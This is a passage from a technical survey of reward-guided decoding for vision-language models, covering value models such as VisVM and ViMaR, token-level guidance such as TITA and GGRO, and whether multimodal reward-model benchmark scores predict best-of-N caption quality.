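Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers can give any score to an unfinished answer, because the loss contains only the scores of complete ones. In their example, a reward model gives 0 to every unfinished answer and the proper score to every complete one. It ranks complete answers perfectly, but software that used it to choose each token would get no guidance until the last token.

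Real reward models are unlikely to be this extreme, because they use the same weights to score fragments and complete answers, and a caption cut off at the end of a sentence looks much like a short complete one. But a fragment's score is not guaranteed to predict the finished answer's score well.

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model directly on fragments of answers. They cut both answers in a preference pair to the same length and keep the original preference label. Many of these labels are misleading, because a caption preferred for its last sentence may have an opening no better than the other's. With enough data these errors average out, and the difference between two fragments' scores gives the probability that the first comes from the better answer.

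The tests used text-only models, with a separate reward model rating the results. For summaries of Reddit posts, the average rating was 1.57 with a reward model trained on complete answers and 2.36 with one trained on fragments, slightly above the 2.2 for best-of-10. For dialogue, the rating rose only from −0.97 to −0.88, well within the margin of error for 100 prompts, while best-of-10 reached 0.17. Training on fragments helps, but it doesn't reliably replace comparing finished answers. The fragment's score is also limited because it reflects how answers in the preference data continued, and the base model may continue differently.

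### What an ideal guide would do

The usual goal is to raise the reward while staying close to the base model, which limits the damage a flawed reward can do. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be the base model's distribution over answers and $\pi$ the distribution under guidance. The goal is to find the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

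The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the guided model closer to the base model. Putting both terms under one average gives

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum $Z(x)$ turns it into one:

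$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The goal then equals $-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is at least zero, reaching zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^{*}$. With $\beta=0.5$, one additional point of reward makes an answer $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the others.

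This formula applies to whole answers, while the base model writes one token at a time. To find the ideal probability of the next token, one adds up $\pi^{*}$ for all answers that begin with the text so far plus that token, and divides by the same sum for the text so far. The result is

$$\pi^{*}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid x,y_{<t}\big]}$$

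Both averages run over all the ways the base model might finish the answer. If 20 tokens remain and each has 10 plausible options, there are $10^{20}$ of them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, express the same rule through the value of a prefix $s$, which is the text so far:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s\big]$$

The ideal rule multiplies each token's base probability by $e^{V/\beta}$, where $V$ is the value of the text including that token, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

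This value differs from the average reward. Suppose two next sentences are equally likely under the base model. After a cautious one, every continuation earns 0.6. After a more ambitious one, half the continuations earn 1.0 and half earn 0. The ambitious sentence has the lower average, 0.5, but with $\beta=0.1$ its value is 0.93, against 0.60 for the cautious one. The ideal rule picks the ambitious sentence about 96% of the time, but would pick it only 27% of the time if it used the averages instead. The ambitious sentence is better only because the guide can steer towards its good continuations later; if the base model finished the answer alone, the cautious sentence would be better.

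As $\beta$ grows, the value approaches the average reward, which *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* uses. As $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the reward of the best possible continuation, the target in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025).

### Learning the value from finished answers

The simplest way to estimate the value of an unfinished answer is to have the base model finish it several times and score the results. For a six-sentence caption, with five candidates at each step and ten trial continuations per candidate, the base model would have to write 750 extra sentences. A value model learns from such continuations in advance and then needs only one pass per candidate.

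Zhou and colleagues train a value model on text. They stop an answer at a random point, let the base model finish it, and record the reward. A network learns to predict the whole distribution of rewards from each opening, so the same network works for any $\beta$. This is ordinary supervised learning with a fixed target. They use the guided model to write the openings, because guidance produces openings that the base model seldom writes, and a value model that wasn't trained on them may score them wrongly. In their mathematics experiments, a 1-billion-parameter value model improved a 70-billion-parameter language model.

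Developers who retrain the base model can avoid scoring unfinished answers. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a training method with the same ideal distribution that needs only the rewards of finished answers and one value per prompt. The token-by-token version of this method, like guided decoding, needs a value for every prefix.

### VisVM adds up the sentences to come

VisVM, which Wang and colleagues published in December 2024, brought value models to image descriptions. The reward $r_i$ for a sentence is its CLIP similarity to the image, so training needs no preference pairs. The value model $V$ learns by *temporal-difference learning*, which compares its prediction for one sentence with its prediction for the next:

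$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_i+\gamma\,V(y_{i+1},I)-V(y_i,I)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_{i+1}$ are consecutive sentences, $I$ is the image, and $\gamma=0.9$ makes later sentences count less. (The paper prints a minus sign before the average, which must be a misprint, because minimising that version would make the errors as large as possible.) Since $V(y_{i+1},I)$ already includes a forecast for the sentence after it, the value comes to represent the average of $r_i+0.9\,r_{i+1}+0.81\,r_{i+2}+\dots$ over the base model's usual continuations.

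Suppose a caption of the kitchen photograph could open in two ways. The similarities below are invented.

| Opening | This sentence | Next | The one after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone is enjoying a big breakfast in a kitchen." | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| "A person stands at a table with a cup and a bowl." | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

The first opening matches the picture better, but the base model is more likely to follow it with pancakes and orange juice that aren't there. A search guided by CLIP alone would choose the first opening, while a well-trained value model would choose the second, whose value is $0.26+0.9\times0.25+0.81\times0.24=0.68$.

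The base model, LLaVA-Next with 7 billion parameters, wrote five captions for each of 9,215 images to provide training data. The team split these captions into 378,000 triplets, each containing a sentence, the next sentence and the image. VisVM is a copy of the base model with a head that outputs one number. Training took 50 hours on eight A100 GPUs. In use, the base model writes six candidates for each sentence, one greedily and five at different temperatures, and the software keeps the one to which VisVM gives the highest value.

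The table compares the search with alternatives on LLaVA-Next. The middle columns show results from automatic tests, where AMBER's coverage measures object recall. The last column shows results from ten people who compared captions for 200 images. All figures are percentages.

| Method | CHAIR-i | Captions with an error | Coverage | VisVM wins / ties / loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5.9 | 32.4 | 63.9 | 75.8 / 5.4 / 18.8 |
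| Best of 30 captions, chosen by GPT-4o | 5.2 | 27.1 | 65.3 | 60.2 / 9.6 / 30.2 |
| Sentence search with CLIP | 5.5 | 28.4 | 66.1 | 62.4 / 6.7 / 30.9 |
| Tree search with CLIP | 4.7 | 25.9 | 67.3 | 44.9 / 15.2 / 39.9 |
| Sentence search with VisVM | 4.6 | 26.2 | 66.8 | |

Comparing VisVM with CLIP is the fairest test of looking ahead, because both searches use the same candidates and VisVM learned from the same CLIP scores. Tree search looks ahead by trying out continuations for each new image. It did about as well as VisVM but took about seven times as much computing, because it can't reuse results from one image on the next.

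Using VisVM instead of CLIP to choose a single sentence makes little difference. In another test, each method chose one sentence from the same six candidates, and the base model finished the caption greedily. Errors appeared in 31.6% of captions with CLIP and 30.9% with VisVM, a gap of three or four captions out of 500. VisVM's benefit in the full search must build up over many sentences.

The quality of the reward may matter more than whether the scorer predicts future rewards. VisVM lowered CHAIR-i on the older LLaVA-1.5 from 10.1% to 8.2%, or by about a fifth. MRGD, which uses a reward model trained on preferences and makes no forecast, cut it by 62% with ten candidates per sentence. The two teams used different images and prompts, and VisVM had only six candidates, but the gap is large. CLIP similarity is a crude reward, and predicting its future total can't correct for what it misses.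 Replacing CLIP with the stronger SigLIP in VisVM's training helped a little, lowering CHAIR-i on LLaVA-Next from 4.6% to 4.4%.

Another flaw is that VisVM receives the image and the current sentence but not the earlier ones. It gives "There is a cup on the table" the same value whether or not the caption has already mentioned the cup, so the score can't discourage repetition or contradiction. The forecast is also less precise than it could be, because what the base model writes next depends on the whole text so far.

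Another weakness is that the model never learned that captions end, possibly because the triplets always include a next sentence. In the paper's example of a rainy street, the winning sentence has a value of 2.27. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a similarity of about 0.23 per sentence, a caption that never ended would have about that value, while a caption of nine sentences would have a value of only about 1.4.

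Captions that VisVM selects can also serve as training data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Next on them, its CHAIR-i fell to 4.3%, slightly lower than with guided decoding.

### ViMaR picks a whole caption and then repairs it

Scoring every sentence of every caption is slow. *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (Deria, Dukre and colleagues, 2025) describes ViMaR, a method that mostly avoids this. The base model writes 30 complete captions, and a value model picks the best. The software then looks for sentences that match the image poorly and for objects the caption leaves out. It generates new candidate sentences only for those problems and adds the one with the highest value. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) considers a similar shortcut for reasoning problems, a one-shot search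 that takes less compute because it doesn't evaluate every step.

ViMaR uses the same temporal-difference loss as VisVM but a different reward. The paper defines the reward as $\delta$ when $\delta\ge\tau$ and as $\tau-\delta$ otherwise, where $\delta$ is the sentence's CLIP similarity and $\tau=0.16$ is a threshold. The paper describes the second case as a negative penalty that grows as $\delta$ falls further below $\tau$, but $\tau-\delta$ is positive in that case. A penalty matching that description would be $\delta-\tau$.

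| CLIP similarity | Reward as printed | Reward as described |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

As printed, the formula rewards a sentence that barely relates to the image 14 times as much as one just under the threshold. If the software used this formula, the damage was probably limited. About 17% of training sentences fall below the threshold, and of those, only sentences with a similarity below 0.08 get a reward higher than their plain similarity. The results don't show which version the team ran.

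On LLaVA-Next, ViMaR lowered CHAIR-i to 4.1% and the share of captions with an error to 23.1%, both lower than VisVM's. People preferred its captions to VisVM's in 64.0% of 300 comparisons, while GPT-4o preferred them in 49.3%. The new reward may not be the only reason for these gains, since ViMaR also trained on about twice as many triplets, some of which came from reference captions. Its first stage also has the reverse of the problem with fragments, because a model trained to score single sentences has to score whole paragraphs.

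ViMaR's reported time was 108 seconds per caption, about four times faster than VisVM's 462, while greedy decoding took 62. However, best-of-30 took 668 seconds in the same test. ViMaR's first stage also writes 30 captions, and the paper doesn't explain how it can do this and make repairs in a sixth of the time. All the times are also unusually long. Greedy decoding took 1.35 seconds in the MRGD experiments, though on a faster GPU and an older model. Repairing only weak sentences should save work, but the fourfold speed-up needs confirmation.

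### TITA adjusts every token

The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes methods in which a reward model changes the probability of each next token. Scoring every possible next token with an ordinary reward model would take a separate pass for each one. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) avoids this for text-only models by using a language model as the reward model. The reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities this model gives to the answer's tokens, so one pass scores every possible next token.

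Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, applied the idea to VLMs under the name TITA. The reward model $\pi_r$ is TinyLLaVA, a VLM with 1.5 billion parameters. It trains on pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ with the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_r\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_{c,t}\mid x,y_{c,<t})-\beta_r\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_{r,t}\mid x,y_{r,<t})\Big)$$

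Here $x$ again covers the image and the prompt, and $\beta_r=0.1$ sets the scale. When the base model writes, the software multiplies the two models' probabilities and picks the token with the largest product:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\lambda}$$

Suppose the base model gives "fork" a probability of 0.5, "knife" 0.4 and "spoon" 0.1, while the reward model gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With $\lambda=0.6$, the combined probabilities are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, so the caption mentions the knife.

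The base VLM produces both answers in each pair, and no person or stronger model labels them. It first answers a question about an image, and this becomes the rejected answer. It then answers the same question about several altered copies of the image, such as flipped copies or copies with different contrast, and merges these answers into the chosen one. GPT-4o preferred the merged answer to the original in 97% of cases on one set of questions and 85% on another. Merging can recover details that one answer missed, such as a billboard beside a road. But an object that the VLM invents for several copies may remain in the merged answer, and the reward model can also learn the style of merged answers.

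The results are strong for the amount of computation used. All figures are percentages except those given in seconds. Critic-V has a second VLM criticise the answer.

| Base model | Method | CHAIR-i | Captions with an error | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | none | 14.9 | 48.8 | |
| | TITA | 5.6 | 20.3 | |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | none | 9.4 | 37.1 | 1.2 |
| | Critic-V | 6.0 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
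| | TITA | 3.8 | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, 27.5 billion | none | 11.7 | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| | Critic-V | 8.3 | 16.7 | 23.5 |
| | TITA | 4.9 | 12.5 | 4.2 |

Training TITA's reward model took 0.4 hours. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 with SeVa, a DPO method that also makes its own preference pairs, took 7.5 hours and led to a CHAIR-i of 5.8%, almost the same as TITA's. On LLaVA-1.5, TITA did about as well as MRGD with ten candidates per sentence (5.76%), and the two started from nearly identical scores. MRGD took five times as long as greedy decoding.

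However, Chen and colleagues don't report recall alongside these CHAIR scores, so some of the drop may come from captions that mention less. They found the best weight, $\lambda=0.6$, on MM-Vet, one of the benchmarks where they report gains. It is also unclear how much the preference training contributes, because averaging two VLMs can cancel some of their separate errors even if neither has learned preferences. Mixing in TinyLLaVA without the preference training would measure that effect.

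The paper's abstract describes the guidance as a ratio between the reward model's and the base model's probabilities, but the decoding rule contains no ratio. This matters because a common word gets a high $\pi_r$ just for being common. Dividing by the base model's probability would leave only how much the reward model's probability differs from it.

### Does a token's score include the future?

Xu and colleagues prove that the sum of log-probabilities can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt. They exponentiate an arbitrary reward and divide by the total over all answers, which gives a probability distribution. Chen and colleagues make the same argument for TITA. But this argument applies to the scores of whole answers, and choosing tokens one by one from the product of two models doesn't generally reproduce the ideal distribution.

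Suppose each model gives the first words A and B a probability of 0.5, and $\lambda=1$. After A, both models give the same two continuations 0.9 and 0.1. After B, the base model gives its two continuations 0.9 and 0.1, but the reward model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The ideal distribution weights each first word by how well the models agree later:

$$A:\;0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82 \qquad B:\;0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$$

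It would choose A 82% of the time. The token-by-token rule chooses A and B equally often because it rescales the probabilities at each step, which discards the information that B leads to a disagreement. The rule accounts for later tokens only to the extent that $\pi_r$ has learned to do so in training.

Training may do this only partly. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that a verdict on a whole answer doesn't determine how to divide the credit among its tokens. If a caption is rejected because it mentions an invented fork, the training loss falls equally whether the reward model lowers the probability of "fork" or of a harmless word earlier in the sentence. A model that has learned from many pairs will probably put most of the penalty on "fork", but the loss for a single pair doesn't require it.

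Later work on this kind of reward model has mostly concerned text. *UniARM* (2026) aims for one model that covers several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and lets users change the balance between them when the answer is generated. A similar model for images could let users choose between precision and recall, as they can with MRGD, but without sampling several sentences.

### Following the reward's gradient

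All these methods choose among words that the base model already considers reasonably likely. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, use the reward model to suggest words instead. Their method, GGRO, works on text-only models:

1. The software monitors the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely.
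2. Where the entropy exceeds a threshold, it computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens, which estimates how much each replacement would raise the score.
3. It inserts the most promising token, and the base model continues until the next uncertain point.
4. It repeats this a few times for the same segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

At the recommended threshold, about one token in ten comes from the gradient. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GGRO raised accuracy on the knowledge and reasoning test MMLU-Pro from 44.1% to 54.0%, compared with 52.5% for best-of-64. The gain in safety was larger. When an attacker had already written the start of a harmful answer, the model continued it 26.2% of the time with GGRO, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 54.0% without guidance. Good continuations are rare in that situation, so drawing more samples helps less than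 proposing new words.

GGRO doesn't solve the problem of scoring fragments, because it applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text without estimating what comes later. A further risk with images is that if the reward model uses text-only shortcuts, its gradient points towards the wording it scores highly, and GGRO would insert that wording directly instead of relying on the base model to produce it.

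### What each method needs

| Method | Learns from | Chooses | Forecast | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisVM | CLIP scores of the VLM's own captions | one of 6 sentences | later CLIP scores | 7.5 times greedy decoding |
| ViMaR | the same, plus reference captions | one of 30 captions, then repairs | none needed for complete captions | 1.7 times greedy decoding |
| TITA | merged and ordinary answers by the same VLM | every token | only what $\pi_r$ has absorbed | 1.1 to 1.2 times greedy decoding |
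| GGRO (text only) | preference pairs, through an existing reward model | tokens at uncertain points, then segments | none | 0.25 to 1.3 times best-of-64 |

Of the methods for images, TITA has the best balance of reported results and compute, although it looks ahead the least. VisVM provides the clearest evidence that looking ahead helps, since it beat CLIP with the same candidates. None of these methods estimates the value in the ideal rule. VisVM and ViMaR predict an average that leaves out the effect of later guidance, and both learn from CLIP instead of human preferences. A value model trained as Zhou and colleagues describe, on finished captions scored by a good multimodal reward model, would combine the missing parts, but it would also inherit the reward model's errors.

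Several 2026 methods reduce hallucinations in VLMs without forecasting. Perceval, from *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, can correct an invented object but can't steer the caption away from one in advance. *Contrast Where It Matters* (November 2026) uses no trained scorer. Like related methods, it compares the base model's predictions with those of an altered version to find words that come from language habits instead of the picture. It also directs the unaltered version towards the relevant parts of the image. It reduced hallucinations in several VLMs without any training, but methods of this kind can't be adjusted for what users prefer in a description beyond its agreement with the image.

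## Does a reward model that does well on benchmarks also choose better answers?

Developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers whose ranking is already known. Benchmark accuracy separates strong reward models from weak ones fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of which of two similar reward models will pick better captions from a base model's own samples.

### What the benchmarks count as correct

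Most benchmarks consist of preference pairs. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it ranks the preferred answer higher, and random guessing scores 50% on average.

Lei Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built *VL-RewardBench* to collect pairs of answers that are hard to judge. They took existing pairs from VLFeedback, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, and from WildVision, a collection of users' preferences. Four small VLMs judged each pair three times, and the team kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. People then removed pairs with wrong or ambiguous labels, including those whose answers were both correct and differed only in style. That left 749 pairs about hallucinations and 183 about general requests. Another 318 pairs contain solutions to exam and mathematics questions with images. In these pairs, a correct solution ranks above a wrong one, and if both are correct, the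 more complete and logical one ranks higher.

This selection explains why some VLMs scored far below 50%. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used as filters, got 28.3% right. Google's Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly drawn pairs from the same kinds of task. A score of 70% on VL-RewardBench therefore doesn't mean that a judge gets 30% of ordinary pairs wrong.

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, cover more kinds of task, with 5,211 triplets of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one:

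| Domain | Triplets | Chosen answer against rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | a correct free-form answer against one with a major error or omission |
| General preference | 654 | the better of two free-form answers that are both correct or both incorrect |
| Knowledge | 630 | a right against a wrong solution to a college exam question |
| Reasoning | 1,096 | right against wrong mathematics or code |
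| Safety | 1,008 | an unbiased against a biased answer, or a right against a wrong verdict on a hateful meme |
| Visual question answering | 1,200 | the correct option or number against a wrong one |

Only the first two domains, about a quarter of the triplets, contain open-ended answers. Three annotators judged each of these pairs and were told to treat major omissions as errors. "This is a photo of a person" fails as a detailed caption by that standard, although it would have a perfect CHAIR score. The released version has 4,711 triplets and omits the memes, because their licence doesn't allow the team to share them.

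*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, December 2025) shifted the focus mostly to generated images. It has 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks: creating images from text, editing images, writing text with images in it, and reasoning about images. For the three generation tasks, nine VLMs first judged the pairs, the team discarded those on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, and people compared the rest. The reasoning questions have known answers, so the chosen response must have both the right answer and reasoning without major errors. None of the four tasks tests plain descriptions of images.

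Best-of-N requires choosing from more than two candidates. In the MR²Bench sets that Yang and colleagues published in April 2026, the reward model must pick the best of four answers, so guessing gives 25%. The sets contain 240 prompts with images and 495 questions about videos. MM-RLHF-RewardBench is stricter in a different way. Zhihong Zhang and colleagues describe its second measure, Acc+, which gives credit for a prompt only if the model ranks all of the prompt's pairs correctly.

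### Scores in 2026

In early 2025, the best judges on Multimodal RewardBench got 72% right. The table gives newer results, with the first four columns from Yang and colleagues and the last from Hu and colleagues.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MR²Bench-Image (best of 4) | MR²Bench-Video (best of 4) | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 64.6 | 87.1 | 50.1 | 72.2 |
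| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 82.4 | 71.2 | 49.7 | 70.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 49.1 | |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.1 | 79.0 | 60.8 | 49.9 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 69.0 | 74.2 | 52.9 | 46.7 | |
| Joint scorer, Molmo2-4B | 82.2 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 50.7 | |

The ranking of the judges changes from one benchmark to the next. GPT-5 is far ahead on MR²Bench-Image but last on Multimodal RewardBench. Part of its lead may come from favouring its own answers, because it is one of the eight models whose answers people ranked for MR²Bench-Image. The joint scorer has the best result on VL-RewardBench but is almost 25 points behind GPT-5 at finding the best of four answers about an image. All these general-purpose judges date from 2025, so current models may do better.

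Small differences in scores between papers mean little, partly because VL-RewardBench results can be averaged in two ways. Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, so hallucination pairs make up 60% of the score, while the macro average used in the table gives the three categories equal weight. *Learning What Matters* reports 73.0% overall and 68.8% macro for Skywork-VL Reward. Scores also depend on which pairs are tested. On a subset translated into other languages for *Lost in Translation* (2026), GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and between 80.6% and 82.5% in all 25 languages.

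In the original tests on Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 76.3%, while human annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Trained reward models have since roughly caught up with it on generated pictures. *RubricRM* (2026) reports 72.0% for pictures made from text and 75.4% for edited ones, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4% and 74.9%. *Think Before You Score* (2026) describes training that raised a smaller model's accuracy from 59.4% to 65.8% on pictures made from text. Trained reward models had more difficulty with reasoning about images. On pairs with text-only answers, UnifiedReward scored 55.1%, barely above the 53.7% of the VLM it was built from, while GPT-5 scored 83.8%.

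In best-of-N, all the candidates come from one model, and these averages can also hide how well a judge compares such candidates. Hu and colleagues found that judges did worse on same-model pairs in all three generation tasks. In text-to-image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different models but only 70.4% of pairs from the same model. Two models often differ in overall ability, and a judge can pick up on that without examining the details. The gap nearly disappeared in the reasoning task, where one answer is wrong or badly argued. Captioning is probably closer to the generation tasks, since two captions by one model usually both contain something right. In the MR²Bench image set, every candidate comes from a different model, so even a best-of-4 score may overstate how well a reward model would do in best-of-N.

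*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) reports that when a judge compares generated images, adding a single worse image can change which one it picks. A test with two candidates can't reveal this.

### Evidence that the scores are useful

Lei Li and colleagues tested whether a judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench predicts how well it does at best-of-N, where it picks one of several answers to a question. Two base models with 7 billion parameters each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a set of college exam questions with images. Six generative judges then picked an answer by comparing pairs. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated strongly with how much they improved the base model's accuracy (0.946 for one base model and 0.914 for the other, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). GPT-4o, the strongest judge, raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%.

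Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on four tasks, with seven judges choosing among eight candidates. For every task and base model, the judges' scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2 had a correlation above 0.8 with how well their chosen candidates did. When GPT-5 chose among GPT-4o's answers to a set of reasoning questions with images, accuracy rose from 32% to 45%.

These correlations are good evidence that a much better judge is also much better at selecting answers, at least for questions with an answer key. But they come from only six judges, and by the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.914 from six points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.40 to 0.99. Some of the pairs in VL-RewardBench also come from MMMU-Pro, so the two measures partly test the same thing. And a judge that can solve an exam question can pick the answer that matches its own solution, which it can't do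 for a request like "Describe this image".

The 16 VLM judges in the original VL-RewardBench tests scored between 28% and 67%. Over a range that wide, almost any measure of general ability would predict which judges choose better answers, but developers more often have to choose between reward models that are a few points apart.

### Two heads with the same score

The small heads that Yueying Li and colleagues trained on damaged captions have much closer scores. One head was trained on edits with a large effect on the CLIP match and another on edits with a small effect. Their scores differed by only 0.6 points on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench that the team considers informative. These categories contain about 3,000 pairs, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

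On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the same two heads were 6.4 points apart. This gap is nearly three times the standard error for 749 pairs, so it is unlikely to be chance alone, although each head comes from a single training run. The head that did worse on hallucinations led by a similar margin on reasoning, so the gaps almost cancel in a macro average. A developer who wants accurate captions but compares only averages could therefore pick the head that is worse at recognising hallucinations.

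A benchmark average can also change for reasons that have little to do with answer quality. The bias questions in Multimodal RewardBench include "Is this person rich or poor?" about a photograph of a stranger. The accepted answer is "unclear", and the rejected one commits to a judgement such as "rich". The heads decided these pairs largely by length, which put the head for the 2-billion-parameter VLM 81 points ahead of the head for the 8-billion-parameter VLM. In a repeat with eight random seeds, the correlation between an answer's score and its length was −0.57 for the smaller VLM and +0.44 for the larger.

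These 508 pairs make up only 11% of the released benchmark but change the overall score by almost 9 points. As a result, the smaller VLM's head scores higher overall (70.8% against 65.9%), even though the larger VLM's head scores higher on the five informative categories (65.8% against 60.2%).

### Choosing one answer from sixteen

The same team then used the heads to choose the best of 16 candidate answers to each prompt. Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters wrote the candidates for 2,500 prompts, including 1,000 requests to describe MSCOCO photographs. Across the tasks, a head's benchmark accuracy didn't predict, positively or negatively, how much it improved the choice.

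On 500 hard questions about photographs, the results depended on which model wrote the answers. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

| How the answer was chosen | 2-billion model's answers | 8-billion model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no choice | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Most common of 16 answers | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Head on the 2-billion VLM | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Head on the 8-billion VLM | 76.2 | 74.0 |
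| Highest probability under the untrained 2-billion VLM | 71.4 | 76.0 |

The head on the larger VLM scores better on the benchmarks, except on the bias questions, but it was 3.6 points worse at choosing among the 8-billion-parameter model's answers. The last row gives more reason to doubt the benchmarks. Scoring answers by the untrained VLM's own probabilities gets only 56.9% on VL-RewardBench, about ten points less than the trained head, but there was no statistically significant difference in how well the two chose answers.

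How much any scorer helped depended mainly on the candidate answers. The 8-billion-parameter model often repeated the same wrong answer, and its most common answer was wrong on about a third of the questions, which makes an outside score valuable. On the standard benchmarks MathVista and MMMU, where agreement between answers was a better sign of correctness, the majority vote beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

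Reward models matter most for captions, because majority voting can't choose among them. The heads trained on edited captions didn't help there. Averaged over two sets of 500 photographs and both base models, 39.7% of the captions picked by the head on the 8-billion-parameter VLM contained a wrong object, compared with 39.1% for a random pick from the 16 candidates and 37.1% for greedy decoding. Better captions were available, since a perfect chooser would have lowered the rate to 7.7%.

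A further test helps explain the failure. The team added damaged copies of captions to the pools, each with one error. The heads ranked the original above its damaged copy at least 93% of the time, so they can detect an error when everything else stays the same. But the scores differed by only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation within a pool. The 16 captions also differ in length, wording and choice of detail, which can easily affect the score more than a wrong object does. The head on the 8-billion-parameter VLM was also sensitive to harmless changes in wording. After edits that kept a caption true, it scored the original higher only 29.1% of the time.

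### Training on the base model's own mistakes

If the heads fail because real captions differ from damaged ones, training on real captions should help. Yueying Li and colleagues did this without human annotators. They graded the base models' own candidates automatically, using CHAIR for captions and the answer key for questions. They then paired correct and wrong candidates for the same prompt and used the resulting 3,462 pairs to train a head on the 2-billion-parameter VLM.

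The table shows the percentage of captions with at least one wrong object (CHAIR-s). "Set A" and "set B" are the two sets of photographs, each with its own prompts.

| How the caption was chosen | Set A, 2 billion | Set A, 8 billion | Set B, 2 billion | Set B, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 34.6 | 37.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 |
| Head trained on edited captions (8-billion VLM) | 37.6 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
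| Head trained on verified pairs | 31.2 | 33.2 | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| The same, without any pairs from set B | | | 32.4 | 35.8 |
| Perfect choice | 6.6 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 9.4 |

The new head lowered CHAIR-s by an average of 5.1 points compared with greedy decoding (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). But it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while a head trained on edited captions scored 67.9%. Its score on the hallucination pairs fell from 76.9% to 68.8%, even as it got better at avoiding hallucinated objects in the base models' captions.

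The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. The benchmark's pairs contain other models' answers, some with errors deliberately inserted with GPT-4V, and edited captions resemble those errors. The verified pairs contain Qwen3-VL's own mistakes. About 70% of the verified pairs concern exam and mathematics questions, so a reward model learns less from them about hallucinations in general.

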